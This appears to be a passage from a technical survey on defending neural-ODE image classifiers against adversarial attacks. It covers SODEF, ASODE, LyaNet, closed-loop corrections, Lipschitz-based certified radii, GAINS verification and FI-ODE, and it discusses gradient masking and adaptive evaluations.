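A displacement along (0, 1, 1) grows at rate 2, even though the total that the third penalty depends on is negative (−10 + 2 + 2 = −6).

Kang and colleagues prove that if the features fill an open region, they can't all be stable equilibria. If they were, f and its Jacobian would be zero throughout the region, so nothing would pull a displaced state back. They then prove that some f meets the conditions on average and has at least one stable equilibrium per class. The proof uses f(z) = −β(z − z_l) around a chosen point z_l of class l, with β small enough to keep f small. But a small β makes the pull weak, and with β = 0.01 a displacement shrinks by only 5% over five units of time.

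The theorem also assumes that the features of different classes don't overlap, and it doesn't bound how far an attack can move an image's features. The ODE comes near the end of the network, so the feature extractor may already have mapped an attacked image into another class's basin.

### The evidence for SODEF

In their main test on an adversarially trained network, Kang and colleagues used a frozen Wide ResNet trained with TRADES as the extractor and ran the ODE for five units of time. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 85.48% to 85.18%. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and each of its four parts, at the usual budgets. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD.

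| Attack | TRADES, L-infinity | With SODEF | TRADES, L2 | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% | 61.74% | 74.35% |
| APGD, targeted | 53.70% | 64.15% | 59.22% | 68.55% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% | 60.31% | 83.15% |
| Square | 59.12% | 62.21% | 72.65% | 76.02% |
| AutoAttack | 53.69% | 57.76% | 59.42% | 67.75% |

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of the four attacks against the TRADES network in the L-infinity test but the strongest once SODEF was added. SOBlock's results under SPSA showed a similar pattern, which suggests that SODEF also masks gradients.

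SODEF's results were more dramatic without adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 with an L2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.87% when the ODE ran for five units of time, 30.66% for seven and 78.80% for eight. Kang and colleagues attribute the rise to convergence, since a longer run leaves less of the perturbation. But accuracy under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, stayed between 86% and 88% for all of these times, so almost all of the rise came from the gradient attacks becoming less successful. On CIFAR-10 with ten units of time, accuracy was 92.67% under cross-entropy APGD, a gradient attack, and 85.55% under Square Attack. Vanishing gradients would explain both why the gradient attacks became less successful with longer runs and why APGD was less successful than Square Attack.

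Kang and colleagues also tested transferred attacks. On CIFAR-10, SODEF was 55.59% accurate under direct PGD, but only 34% accurate on PGD examples made for a ResNet-18 without an ODE. They acknowledge gradient masking as a possible reason.

A simplified version passed the same check, with 29.2% accuracy under direct PGD and at least 43.9% on transferred examples. Its ODE was dz/dt = −CCᵀz, where C is a trained matrix. If C has full rank, zero is the only equilibrium and images of every class move towards it, so separate basins can't explain this version's robustness. Without the ODE, accuracy under PGD was 20.5% with the fixed classifier and 2.6% with an ordinary trainable one. About two-thirds of the gain from 2.6% to 29.2% therefore came from the fixed classifier.

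*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* retested SODEF on top of TRADES, using 1,000 images. It generated the adversarial images by attacking the TRADES network alone, then tested SODEF on them.

| Budget | TRADES alone | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| L2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

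Transferring AutoAttack's output is a poor test because AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails. It fails against the TRADES network on more than half of the images, so most of the images passed to SODEF were unperturbed. AutoAttack also stops increasing the error once the label is wrong. The stronger test ran APGD for 100 steps with three losses and transferred the result whether or not it had fooled the TRADES network.

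SODEF's deficit of one or two points could be chance in a sample of this size, but the reported gains of 4 and 8 points did not appear. SODEF also doubled the inference time. This test did not include the versions without adversarial training.

### Making every clean image an equilibrium

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2022) moves the ODE to the front of the network and lets f depend on time. The model, ASODE, uses the ODE as a filter meant to return a perturbed image to its clean original before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Its training loss includes SODEF's penalties and two further terms. One penalises fast changes in f over time, because negative eigenvalues alone don't stabilise a time-varying system. The other trains the ODE to return randomly altered images to their originals.

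Li and colleagues argue that SODEF only keeps perturbations from growing, whereas asymptotic stability removes them. This objection depends on terminology, because Kang and colleagues call an equilibrium Lyapunov stable when all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, and that condition already implies asymptotic stability.

ASODE's own guarantee relies on two assumptions that contradict each other. It requires every clean image to be an asymptotically stable equilibrium, and it assumes that each clean image is surrounded by other clean images. If two clean images a tiny distance apart are both equilibria, a trajectory that starts at one stays there and never converges to the other, so neither attracts all its neighbours, which asymptotic stability requires it to do. Kang and colleagues had already proved this for SODEF's features. Training only requires a finite number of images to be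 equilibria, which is possible, but then the theorem doesn't cover new images.

Under PGD attack, ASODE scored 57.35% on CIFAR-10 and SODEF scored 55.59%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the scores were 46.85% and 45.25%, less than half of what ordinary PGD training achieves. The CIFAR-10 comparison may mix two budgets. Li and colleagues give theirs as 0.031, but their SODEF scores match the ones Kang and colleagues reported for a budget of 0.1 to two decimal places. The main results cover only FGSM and PGD, so they don't show whether ASODE masks gradients.

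### LyaNet: making the loss fall along the trajectory

SODEF and ASODE try to create equilibria and rely on the rest of the training to match them with the right labels. *LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) builds the label into the stability condition. It uses the classification loss as a Lyapunov function, a nonnegative function V of the state that decreases along trajectories and reaches zero at the target. If dV/dt ≤ −κV for some κ > 0, then V(t) ≤ e^{−κt} V(0), so the prediction should converge quickly to the correct label.

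For a state η and an image x, the training penalty is

max{0, ∂V/∂η · f(η, x, t) + κV(η)},

the amount by which the loss falls too slowly. One training method averages this penalty over random states and times, which avoids solving the ODE. The other, meant for very large states, averages it along computed trajectories.

V depends on the correct label, which the network doesn't have at test time, so f has to infer the label from the image. LyaNet supplies the image to f at every moment and starts every run from the same state, η = 0. An attack therefore changes the dynamics throughout the run instead of displacing the starting point, and the state may converge to the wrong prediction.

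Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Suppose the loss on the clean image ends at no more than δ, and a constant L limits how strongly an input change affects the dynamics. For input changes of up to ε, the label stays correct if

δ + (Lε/κ)(1 − e^{−κ}) ≤ log 2.

A cross-entropy loss of log 2 means the right class has a probability of one half. The second term is the extra loss an attack can maintain against the pull of the dynamics. With κ = 5 and Lε = 2, this term is about 0.40, so δ can be at most 0.30. Speeding up the dynamics doesn't help much, because multiplying f by ten multiplies both κ and L by ten and leaves their ratio unchanged.

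The table compares LyaNet, trained on random states, with a neural ODE of the same design trained in the ordinary way. The accuracies are converted from the error rates in the original.

| Dataset | Neural ODE, clean | LyaNet, clean | Neural ODE, PGD 8/255 | LyaNet, PGD 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 91.3% | 92.1% | 22.1% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 82.8% | 24.3% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

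The attack behind the 17-point gain on CIFAR-10 was probably weak. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 23.6% accuracy under it, though such networks usually fall to about zero under PGD at this budget. With an L2 budget of 0.5, LyaNet's lead on CIFAR-10 was only 0.7 points. LyaNet also drives the loss towards zero, and PGD on cross-entropy can fail there, so CW or Square Attack would be a better test.

Training along trajectories reduced a larger continuous-depth network's accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10 from 11.2% to 9.0%. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the time steps were too coarse for the continuous-time guarantee to apply.

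### Correcting the state at every layer

Instead of training the dynamics to pull states back, Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, keep a trained network's weights and compute corrections for each image during inference. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who introduced neural ODEs.) In a later version of the method, the layers compute

x_{k+1} = φ_k(x_k + u_k),

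which is the formula for a layerwise attack with the defender's correction u_k in place of the adversary's r_k. The defender can't simply choose u_k to lower the loss, because that would require knowing the label. The corrections instead move each hidden state closer to the states that clean images produce.

Chen and colleagues measure how far a state is from typical clean states by fitting a compressed description of the clean states at several depths, using either principal component analysis (PCA) or a small autoencoder. Compressing and reconstructing a typical clean state changes it little, so a large reconstruction error suggests a perturbation. For each image, the method takes these steps.

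1. Set every correction to zero and run the network.
2. Backpropagate the reconstruction errors from all the layers.
3. Adjust every u_k to reduce the total error plus a penalty on the size of the corrections.
4. Run the network with the new corrections, repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, and classify the image.

These are the forward and backward passes of Pontryagin's maximum principle, which YOPO uses to construct attacks.

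The linear case shows what the corrections can remove. Suppose the clean states lie in a subspace, and split a displacement into a part z∥ along the subspace and a part z⊥ perpendicular to it. With a penalty of weight c, the best correction at a layer multiplies the perpendicular part by α = c/(1 + c) and leaves the parallel part alone. If the layers themselves preserve lengths, the displacement after t layers satisfies

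‖ξ_t‖² = α^{2t} ‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖².

With c = 0.1, two layers of corrections shrink the part of a displacement perpendicular to the subspace from 0.03 to 0.00025, but leave a parallel part of 0.01 unchanged. An attacker who knows the subspace can put the whole displacement, of length 0.032, along it, where the corrections have no effect. Clean states of all classes lie in the same subspace, so the method pulls a state towards clean data in general and not towards the right class.

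Chen and colleagues tested the method on an ordinarily trained ResNet-20, which had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. PCA corrections raised this to 50% at a budget of 2/255, 31% at 4/255 and 11% at 8/255, but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 88%. Under the CW attack, accuracy with the corrections was 75% or 76% at all three budgets, perhaps because CW stops just across the decision boundary. Correcting every layer gave 25 to 43 percentage points more accuracy under PGD than projecting only the input. On a PGD-trained network, the corrections raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 40% to 46%.

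### An attacker who knows about the corrections

The attacks in these tests targeted the network without its corrections. Chen and colleagues argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to steer the corrections to zero and differentiate through the whole optimisation. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* rejects both arguments, because a defence can fail while its corrections are nonzero and the attacker can approximate the gradient.

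The pretrained networks weren't public, so the evaluators trained their own ResNet-20 and searched for settings that roughly reproduced the published results. At each step, the adaptive attack runs the full defence, treats the final corrections as constants, and backpropagates only through the last forward pass. This ignores how the attack changes the corrections, much as YOPO ignores changes in the costate during its inner steps. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 2/255.

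| Network and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No corrections, 20-step PGD | 0% |
| With corrections, PGD on the underlying network | 34.5% |
| With corrections, adaptive PGD | 9.5% |
| With corrections, adaptive APGD | 5.6% |

The 34.5% is lower than the original 50%, probably in part because the reproduction was imperfect. But the fall from 34.5% to 5.6% is within the same model and comes entirely from better attacks. The remaining gain is 5.6 points at a quarter of the usual budget, and inference takes 59 times as long.

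The evaluation found that none of nine defences that optimise or iterate during inference significantly improved on static networks, and four made an already robust network less robust. It recommends testing such defences with high-loss perturbations transferred from the original network, even those that failed against it, and also with attacks that need no gradients.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, extended the method with better autoencoders and a faster solver. They also argued that projection could give real robustness. For a random linear classifier in d dimensions and data in an r-dimensional subspace, the expected ratio of the margin without projection to the margin with it is at most √(r/d). With r = 100 and d = 3,072, the bound is 0.18. But a trained classifier isn't random and may be sensitive along the same directions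 in which clean images vary.

The main experiments assume an "oblivious" attacker, who knows the underlying network but not the corrections. A white-box test is in an appendix. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the corrections raised the accuracy of an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet from 0% to 75.39%. This is above the best score on RobustBench, but RobustBench scores are measured under attacks on the complete model.

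SODEF's transfer problem probably also applies to adversarially trained networks. One ResNet-18 classified 82.39% of clean images and 48.72% of attacked images correctly, so AutoAttack changed the predicted label of only 33.67% of the images. If the test used AutoAttack's default output, the other 66% reached the corrected network unperturbed. The reported accuracy of 66.61% would then be weak evidence of robustness, even against an oblivious attacker.

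### A replaceable module for leaked models

*Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure* (Shin, Yun and Bae, 2026) makes the attacker's incomplete knowledge part of the threat model. An attacker has obtained a copy of a network, and the defender inserts a small ODE module into the original, training only the module and the batch normalisation statistics. The module solves

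dx/dt = −Wᵀσ(Wx) − 0.12x + F(x(0)),

where σ is the ReLU function and F is a small trained layer. Shin and colleagues chose this form because Hopfield networks, on which they based it, settle into stable states.

However, these equations don't create a separate basin for each class. With F(x(0)) held fixed, the Jacobian is −WᵀDW − 0.12I, where the diagonal matrix D contains the slopes of σ, all 0 or 1. Its logarithmic norm is at most −0.12, so all trajectories converge to a single equilibrium. A perturbed image changes F(x(0)) and moves that equilibrium, as an attack on LyaNet can. Any purification must therefore come from what the module learns from adversarial examples.

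On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 network with the module reached 90.4% clean accuracy and averaged 84.8% under FGSM, PGD and CW attacks made for the leaked copy, which doesn't contain the module. Adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network reached 76.9% clean accuracy and averaged 75.6% under attack. These figures measure resistance to transferred attacks, so they aren't comparable with RobustBench scores. If the module leaks too, the defender resets and retrains it, hoping to finish before the attacker can exploit the leak.

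The module worked better near the input. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, average accuracy under the same three transferred attacks was 58.2% with the module after the second activation layer and 34.9% after the fourth. Shin and colleagues explain this by arguing that later layers amplify a perturbation, which makes it harder to remove. If that is right, SODEF's position at the end of the network is a disadvantage.

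## What can be proved about the robustness of a continuous-depth network?

Several defences in the previous section lost most of their apparent robustness under attacks on the complete model. A proof covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including those that no attack has found, so gradient masking can't inflate the robustness it establishes.

### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose a network outputs one score per class and has Lipschitz constant L, so that an input change of L2 length ε moves the output by at most Lε. To change the label, an attack has to close the margin m between the score of the right class and the highest other score. The most efficient way is to lower one score and raise the other equally, so an output change of length r closes a margin of at most √2 r. The label therefore can't change for any input change shorter than

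m/(√2 L),

which is the certified radius of that image. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, rely on this condition, which comes from earlier work on ordinary networks.

For a neural ODE, L is the flow's growth bound times the norms of the layers before and after it. If the flow runs for one unit of time with a logarithmic norm of at most 0.2, and is followed by a linear layer of norm 1.5, then L = 1.5 × e^{0.2}, or about 1.83. An image with scores of 2.1 and 1.2 then has a margin of 0.9 and a certified radius of 0.35. If we know only that the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 3, Grönwall's bound gives an L of about 30 and a radius of 0.02.

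An L2 radius of 0.35 is less useful against L-infinity attacks. On a CIFAR-10 image, it guarantees the label against all such attacks only up to a change of about 1.6/255 per pixel value, a fifth of the usual budget.

### Why contraction alone certifies nothing

A contracting flow makes L small, but it can shrink the margin just as much. For example, if two classes sit at −1 and 1 with the decision boundary at 0, running dx/dt = −x for one unit of time shrinks every perturbation to 0.37 of its size. Each class's distance from the boundary also shrinks from 1 to 0.37, so it still takes an input change of 1 to cross the boundary. Contraction improves the certificate only if it shrinks the worst perturbations more than it shrinks the margin.

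The bistable equation dx/dt = x − x³ has the opposite problem. After five units of time, an input of 0.3 has almost reached 1, and only a change of more than 0.3 can send it to the wrong side. But displacements near 0 grow by a factor of e⁵, or 148, so the flow's Lipschitz constant is 148 and the certified radius is 1/148, or about 0.007. Because the same constant applies to every input, it includes the stretching at the boundary between basins even for inputs far from that boundary. Dynamics that pull states towards the right answer can therefore be robust and still get very poor certificates from a single Lipschitz constant.

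### Layers that cannot expand distances

Meunier and colleagues used an ODE to design discrete layers with L = 1. The design starts from the symmetric part of the Jacobian, which alone determines whether displacements grow. If the dynamics are

dx/dt = −∇P(x) + Ax,

where P is a convex function (the potential) and A is skew-symmetric, then the symmetric part is minus the Hessian of P and has no positive eigenvalues. No two trajectories can move apart. The term Ax only rotates displacements. It has to be linear, because Meunier and colleagues show that any function with a skew-symmetric Jacobian everywhere is linear.

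An Euler step can break this guarantee, so the two terms need separate treatment. For the potential, let ξ be the gap between two states and Δ the difference between their gradients ∇P. One step of size h gives

‖ξ − hΔ‖² = ‖ξ‖² − 2h⟨ξ, Δ⟩ + h²‖Δ‖².

If ∇P has Lipschitz constant K, convexity implies ⟨ξ, Δ⟩ ≥ ‖Δ‖²/K. The right-hand side is then at most ‖ξ‖² − h(2/K − h)‖Δ‖², so the gap can't grow as long as

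h ≤ 2/K.

This condition is much less restrictive than the one for a general contracting flow in the section on solvers. With μ = −0.1 and C = 10, the general condition requires steps below 0.002. For a convex potential with K = 10, steps of up to 0.2 are safe, even if some displacements don't shrink.

The convex potential layer takes the largest safe step:

x_{k+1} = x_k − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx_k + b).

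Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU, with slopes between 0 and 1. The Hessian of the potential is WᵀDW, where D contains those slopes, so K is at most ‖W‖². If x is a single number, W = 3, b = 0 and σ is ReLU, then K is 9 and the layer computes −|x|, which never increases the distance between two inputs. With a step of 3/9 instead of 2/9, the layer would turn a positive x into −2x, doubling the distance between positive inputs.

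Rotation needs a different solver, because explicit Euler lengthens displacements and implicit Euler shortens them. The midpoint method applies A to the average of the old and new states and preserves lengths exactly. This method yields the Cayley layer and the exact solution yields the skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), both existing designs. Meunier and colleagues used only the potential term in their own networks. They resized the state by padding it with zeros or cutting off entries, neither of which increases distances.

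The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for three L2 budgets. SOC+ uses a different activation function and adds a training term that rewards large certificates.

| Network | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential, largest | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| Cayley | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC, 20 layers | 78.0% | 62.7% | 46.0% | 30.3% |
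| SOC+, 20 layers | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the largest convex potential network had a certified accuracy of 33.4% at 36/255, slightly below SOC's 34.4%. The other networks in the table also date from about 2021, so it doesn't compare the layer with today's best certified networks. Even so, certified accuracy is far below accuracy measured under attack. Wu and colleagues' 2025 transformer kept 86.06% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5, while no network in the table certifies more than 36% at 108/255, or 0.42.

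Part of the gap comes from the certificate, which uses a Lipschitz bound of 1. Convex potential layers can shrink displacements, so the network's true Lipschitz constant may be well below 1. Under ten-step PGD with an L2 budget of 0.8, the smallest convex potential network was more than ten percentage points more accurate than a SOC network, although their certified accuracies were similar.

In a related network, the step was fixed at 1 regardless of ‖W‖, which gives up the guarantee. This network reached 85.1% clean accuracy and 61.5% accuracy under PGD at 36/255. The largest certified network is guaranteed more than 61.5% accuracy against every attack of this size.

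The proof also depends on ‖W‖, which the software estimates by power iteration. This method approaches the true value from below. If every estimate were 1% too low, each layer could stretch a displacement by 4%, and the 135 layers of the largest network could stretch it about 200-fold. Meunier and colleagues therefore use 100 iterations when they compute certificates, compared with one per training step.

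A network can also include expanding layers if contracting layers compensate for them. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) alternates an expanding flow with a contracting one. If distances grow at a rate of at most ℓ for a time s, and then shrink at a rate of at least m for a time t, the two flows together don't increase distances when e^{ℓs − mt} ≤ 1. For example, expansion at rate 1 for 0.5 units of time needs contraction at rate 0.25 for at least 2 units of time.

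### Controlling the logarithmic norm

In the model that Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues study, dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), the Jacobian DA is generally not symmetric. Take

A = [[−1, 2], [−2, −1]]

and an activation function with slopes between 0.1 and 1. If both units have a slope of 1, the logarithmic norm is −1 and every displacement shrinks. If the slopes are 1 and 0.1, the rotation no longer cancels in the symmetric part, and the logarithmic norm rises to 0.46. A certificate has to use the larger value, which allows growth by a factor of 1.58 per unit of time.

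The logarithmic norm of DA is a convex function of the slopes, so its maximum occurs where every slope is at one end of its range. Two units give four such combinations to check, but 100 units give 2^100, so finding the worst slopes requires a numerical search algorithm.

Once the worst case is known, training can change the weights to improve it. In the example, subtracting 1.85 from both diagonal entries of A brings the maximum just below zero. De Marinis and colleagues look for the smallest change to the weights that reaches a chosen target. The resulting growth factor can go into the formula for the certified radius. A penalty that encourages contraction during training gives a certificate only after someone has bounded the trained network's logarithmic norm over all the states that can occur.

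### Verifying an adaptive solver

All these bounds assume either the exact flow or a fixed set of steps. With fixed steps, a neural ODE unrolls into an ordinary feed-forward network, so standard verification tools apply. An adaptive solver is harder to verify because its steps depend on the input. A small range of inputs can produce a continuous range of step sizes, and so infinitely many computations.

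*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) makes the number of computations finite by changing the solver. Its system, GAINS, changes the step size only by a fixed factor, such as 2. With a factor of 2, the solver halves the step and tries again if the estimated error exceeds the permitted error. If the estimated error is so small that a doubled step should still be acceptable (below 1/32 of the permitted error for a fifth-order method), it doubles the next step. Otherwise it keeps the same step size. The first step size is a constant learned in training, so it doesn't depend on the input.

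There are still exponentially many possible sequences of steps, but many of them pass through the same combination of time and step size. GAINS uses a graph to merge sequences where they share such a combination. Suppose the integration runs from 0 to 1 and the first step size is 1/2.

1. The verifier computes bounds on the error ratio for all inputs in the range. If the ratio could be on either side of 1, the solver might accept the step and reach time 1/2, or reject it and stay at time 0 with a step of 1/4.
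2. The verifier follows both possibilities. From time 0 with a step of 1/4, the solver might reach time 1/4 and then either keep that step or double it.
3. Whenever two sequences arrive at the same time with the same step size, the verifier replaces their two sets of bounds with one set that covers both.
4. At time 1, the remaining bounds cover every state that any input in the range could produce.

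With merging, the number of solver steps to analyse grows roughly with the square of the integration time.

The simplest bounds are intervals, but these become loose quickly. For dx/dt = −x/2, one Euler step of size 1 maps inputs between 1.9 and 2.1 to outputs between 0.95 and 1.05. Interval arithmetic bounds the rate between −1.05 and −0.95 and adds this to the input interval, which gives outputs between 0.85 and 1.15. The contracting step appears to expand because interval arithmetic treats the state and its rate as independent, although both depend on the same x. GAINS therefore also keeps bounds that are linear functions of the input, which would give the exact range here. Where two sequences supply different upper bounds u₁ and u₂, it writes their maximum as u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁) and applies the standard linear bound for ReLU.

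Zeqiri and colleagues tested a network with two convolutional layers and one ODE on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, with perturbations bounded in the L-infinity norm. GAINS training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

| Training | Clean | Under attack, 0.1 | Certified, 0.1 | Certified, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
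| GAINS, budget 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 0.2% |
| GAINS, budget 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 79.7% |

The adversarially trained network may well be robust, but the bounds on it are too loose to prove that it is. Training with GAINS produces a network that is easier to verify but lowers clean accuracy by four to seven points. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy fell further, from 88.6% to 75.1%, and certified accuracy at 0.1 was 62.5%.

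Zeqiri and colleagues also attacked the solver's sequence of steps. At a budget of 0.1, they could change it on 98.9% of images for the ordinary network and 73.4% for the first GAINS network. A verifier that assumed the clean image's steps would therefore usually analyse the wrong computation.

The method also works for forecasting. On medical time series with the last 24 hours of data hidden, GAINS training hardly changed the average error (0.515 against 0.512). For input perturbations of up to 0.05, the error was certified to stay within 10% plus 0.01 of its unperturbed value in 96.2% of cases after GAINS training, and in none after ordinary training.

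### Keeping the state in the right region

A different kind of proof avoids following trajectories. A set of states is forward invariant if no trajectory that enters it can leave. To prove this, control theorists use a barrier function b(x), which is nonnegative inside the set and negative outside. In the definition given by *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026), which applies the idea to motion planning, b must satisfy

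db/dt ≥ −α(b),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Inside the set, b may fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero. At the edge it can't fall at all.

Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, applied forward invariance to classification, building on LyaNet. (This is a different group from the one that built SONet.) The image again enters the dynamics at every moment, and the state is a list of class probabilities, which start out equal. The set to protect contains the states in which the correct class leads. On its boundary, where the correct class ties with another, the lead must grow at a rate of at least

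√2 · L_f · ε,

where L_f limits how strongly the image affects the dynamics. A perturbation of length ε can reduce the growth rate by at most this amount, so the lead still can't become negative. The networks have L_f = 1 by construction. For ε = 0.141, the lead has to grow at a rate of about 0.2 at every point of the boundary.

A barrier condition also keeps the state a valid list of probabilities. At each moment, the method replaces the network's output with the nearest rates of change that add up to zero and don't push any probability below zero. For example, at probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), the raw rates (1, 0, −2) become (0.5, −0.5, 0). For a fixed state, this projection never increases the difference between the rates for two images, so L_f remains 1.

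Huang and colleagues check the whole boundary by covering it with a grid of points, 41 million for ten classes, and proving the condition in a small neighbourhood of each. With a simple Lipschitz bound for the neighbourhoods, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 33.5%. CROWN, a tighter verifier, raised it to 42.3% but took 240 seconds instead of 2.8. The number of grid points rises steeply with the number of classes, so this approach is hard to extend to CIFAR-100.

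On MNIST, FI-ODE certified 95.75% of test images at an L2 budget of 0.1 and 81.65% at 0.2. These results aren't comparable with those of GAINS, because an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows changes up to 28 times as large in L2 norm. The CIFAR-10 results can be compared with those of Meunier and colleagues, who used the same L2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.141. Clean accuracy was almost identical, at 78.3% for FI-ODE and 78.5% for the largest convex potential network, but certified accuracy was 42.3% for FI-ODE and 64.4% for the convex potential network, whose simpler proof bounds each layer and multiplies the bounds.

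Most of FI-ODE's certified accuracy also seems to come from limiting the Lipschitz constant. LyaNet with that limit alone reached 41.4% certified accuracy. With a focus on boundary states during training but no limit, its certified accuracy was zero, although its accuracy under attack was 74.8%, higher than the full method's 67.5%.

*On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) enforces a barrier condition while the model runs. At each solver step, the method solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest change to some of the weights or inputs that satisfies the condition. In one test, a neural ODE had to follow a spiral without entering forbidden areas. The plain model entered them, while the corrected models stayed outside. This approach suits a robot that has to avoid a known obstacle. It doesn't transfer directly to classification, because the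 condition would be that the correct class has the highest score, and the correct class is unknown at test time.

*Certifiably Robust Neural ODE With Learning-Based Barrier Function* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses barrier functions in training and gives a statistical guarantee for classification. The guarantee relies on the scenario approach, which bounds the probability that a condition that holds on a sample of cases will fail on a new one. It describes how often robustness should hold for new inputs, whereas a certified radius applies to one particular image.

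### The exact flow and the computed solution

FI-ODE proves a property of the differential equation, but the model's prediction comes from a solver. The proofs for convex potential layers and GAINS apply to the computation itself, apart from rounding errors. A proof about the flow carries over only if we can also bound the solver's error. If the computed scores are always within a distance e of the exact ones, the errors on the clean and perturbed inputs can both work against us, and the certified radius falls to

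(m/√2 − 2e)/L.

In the first example, an error of 0.05 would reduce the radius from 0.35 to 0.29. An adaptive solver's tolerance can't be used directly as e, because it controls only an estimate of the error in each step and doesn't guarantee a limit on the total error.

Forward invariance can fail in the same way, because a large Euler step can carry a state across a boundary that exact trajectories never cross, as it did under dx/dt = −3x. FI-ODE's barrier for keeping probabilities nonnegative lets a probability near zero fall at a rate of about twice its value, so Euler steps of up to about 0.49 would keep it nonnegative. But the condition on the lead of the correct class needs a separate proof, because a finite step can jump across the boundary where the dynamics were checked in the original proof.

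### Shapes a flow cannot separate

The properties that make a flow easy to analyse also limit what it can classify. Suppose class A is the point 0 on a line, and class B consists of −1 and 1. A one-dimensional flow keeps points in order, so A always stays between the two points of B, and no single threshold can separate the classes.

The same happens in the plane when class A fills a disk and class B fills a ring around it. A flow is continuous and invertible, so the image of the ring still surrounds the image of the disk. A straight line with the whole image of the ring on one side also has everything inside it on that side, including the image of the disk. A linear classifier after the flow must therefore make mistakes, however long the flow runs. Dupont and colleagues described this limit in 2019. As Purohit notes, they addressed it with the augmented neural ODE, which gives the state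 extra dimensions.

One extra coordinate z, starting at 0, is enough to separate the disk from the ring. Suppose x and y stay fixed and dz/dt = 1 − x² − y². If the disk has radius 0.5 and the ring begins at radius 1.5, then after one unit of time z is at least 0.75 on the disk and at most −1.25 on the ring, so the plane z = 0 lies between them.

Without the extra dimension, a flow can fit a finite training set by squeezing the disk out through a gap between the ring's training points. But it then misclassifies new points in the gap and has to strongly stretch the space around them, which makes the Lipschitz constant large and the certified radii small. The limit applies only to the part of the network that is a flow. Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers before the ODE, and these can rearrange the classes first.

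It doesn't apply to every discrete layer derived from a flow, either. The convex potential layer that computes −|x| sends both −1 and 1 to −1 and leaves 0 where it is, so a threshold at −0.5 separates the two classes. The layer can merge −1 and 1 because it takes the largest step the proof allows, whereas an exact flow never merges two states.
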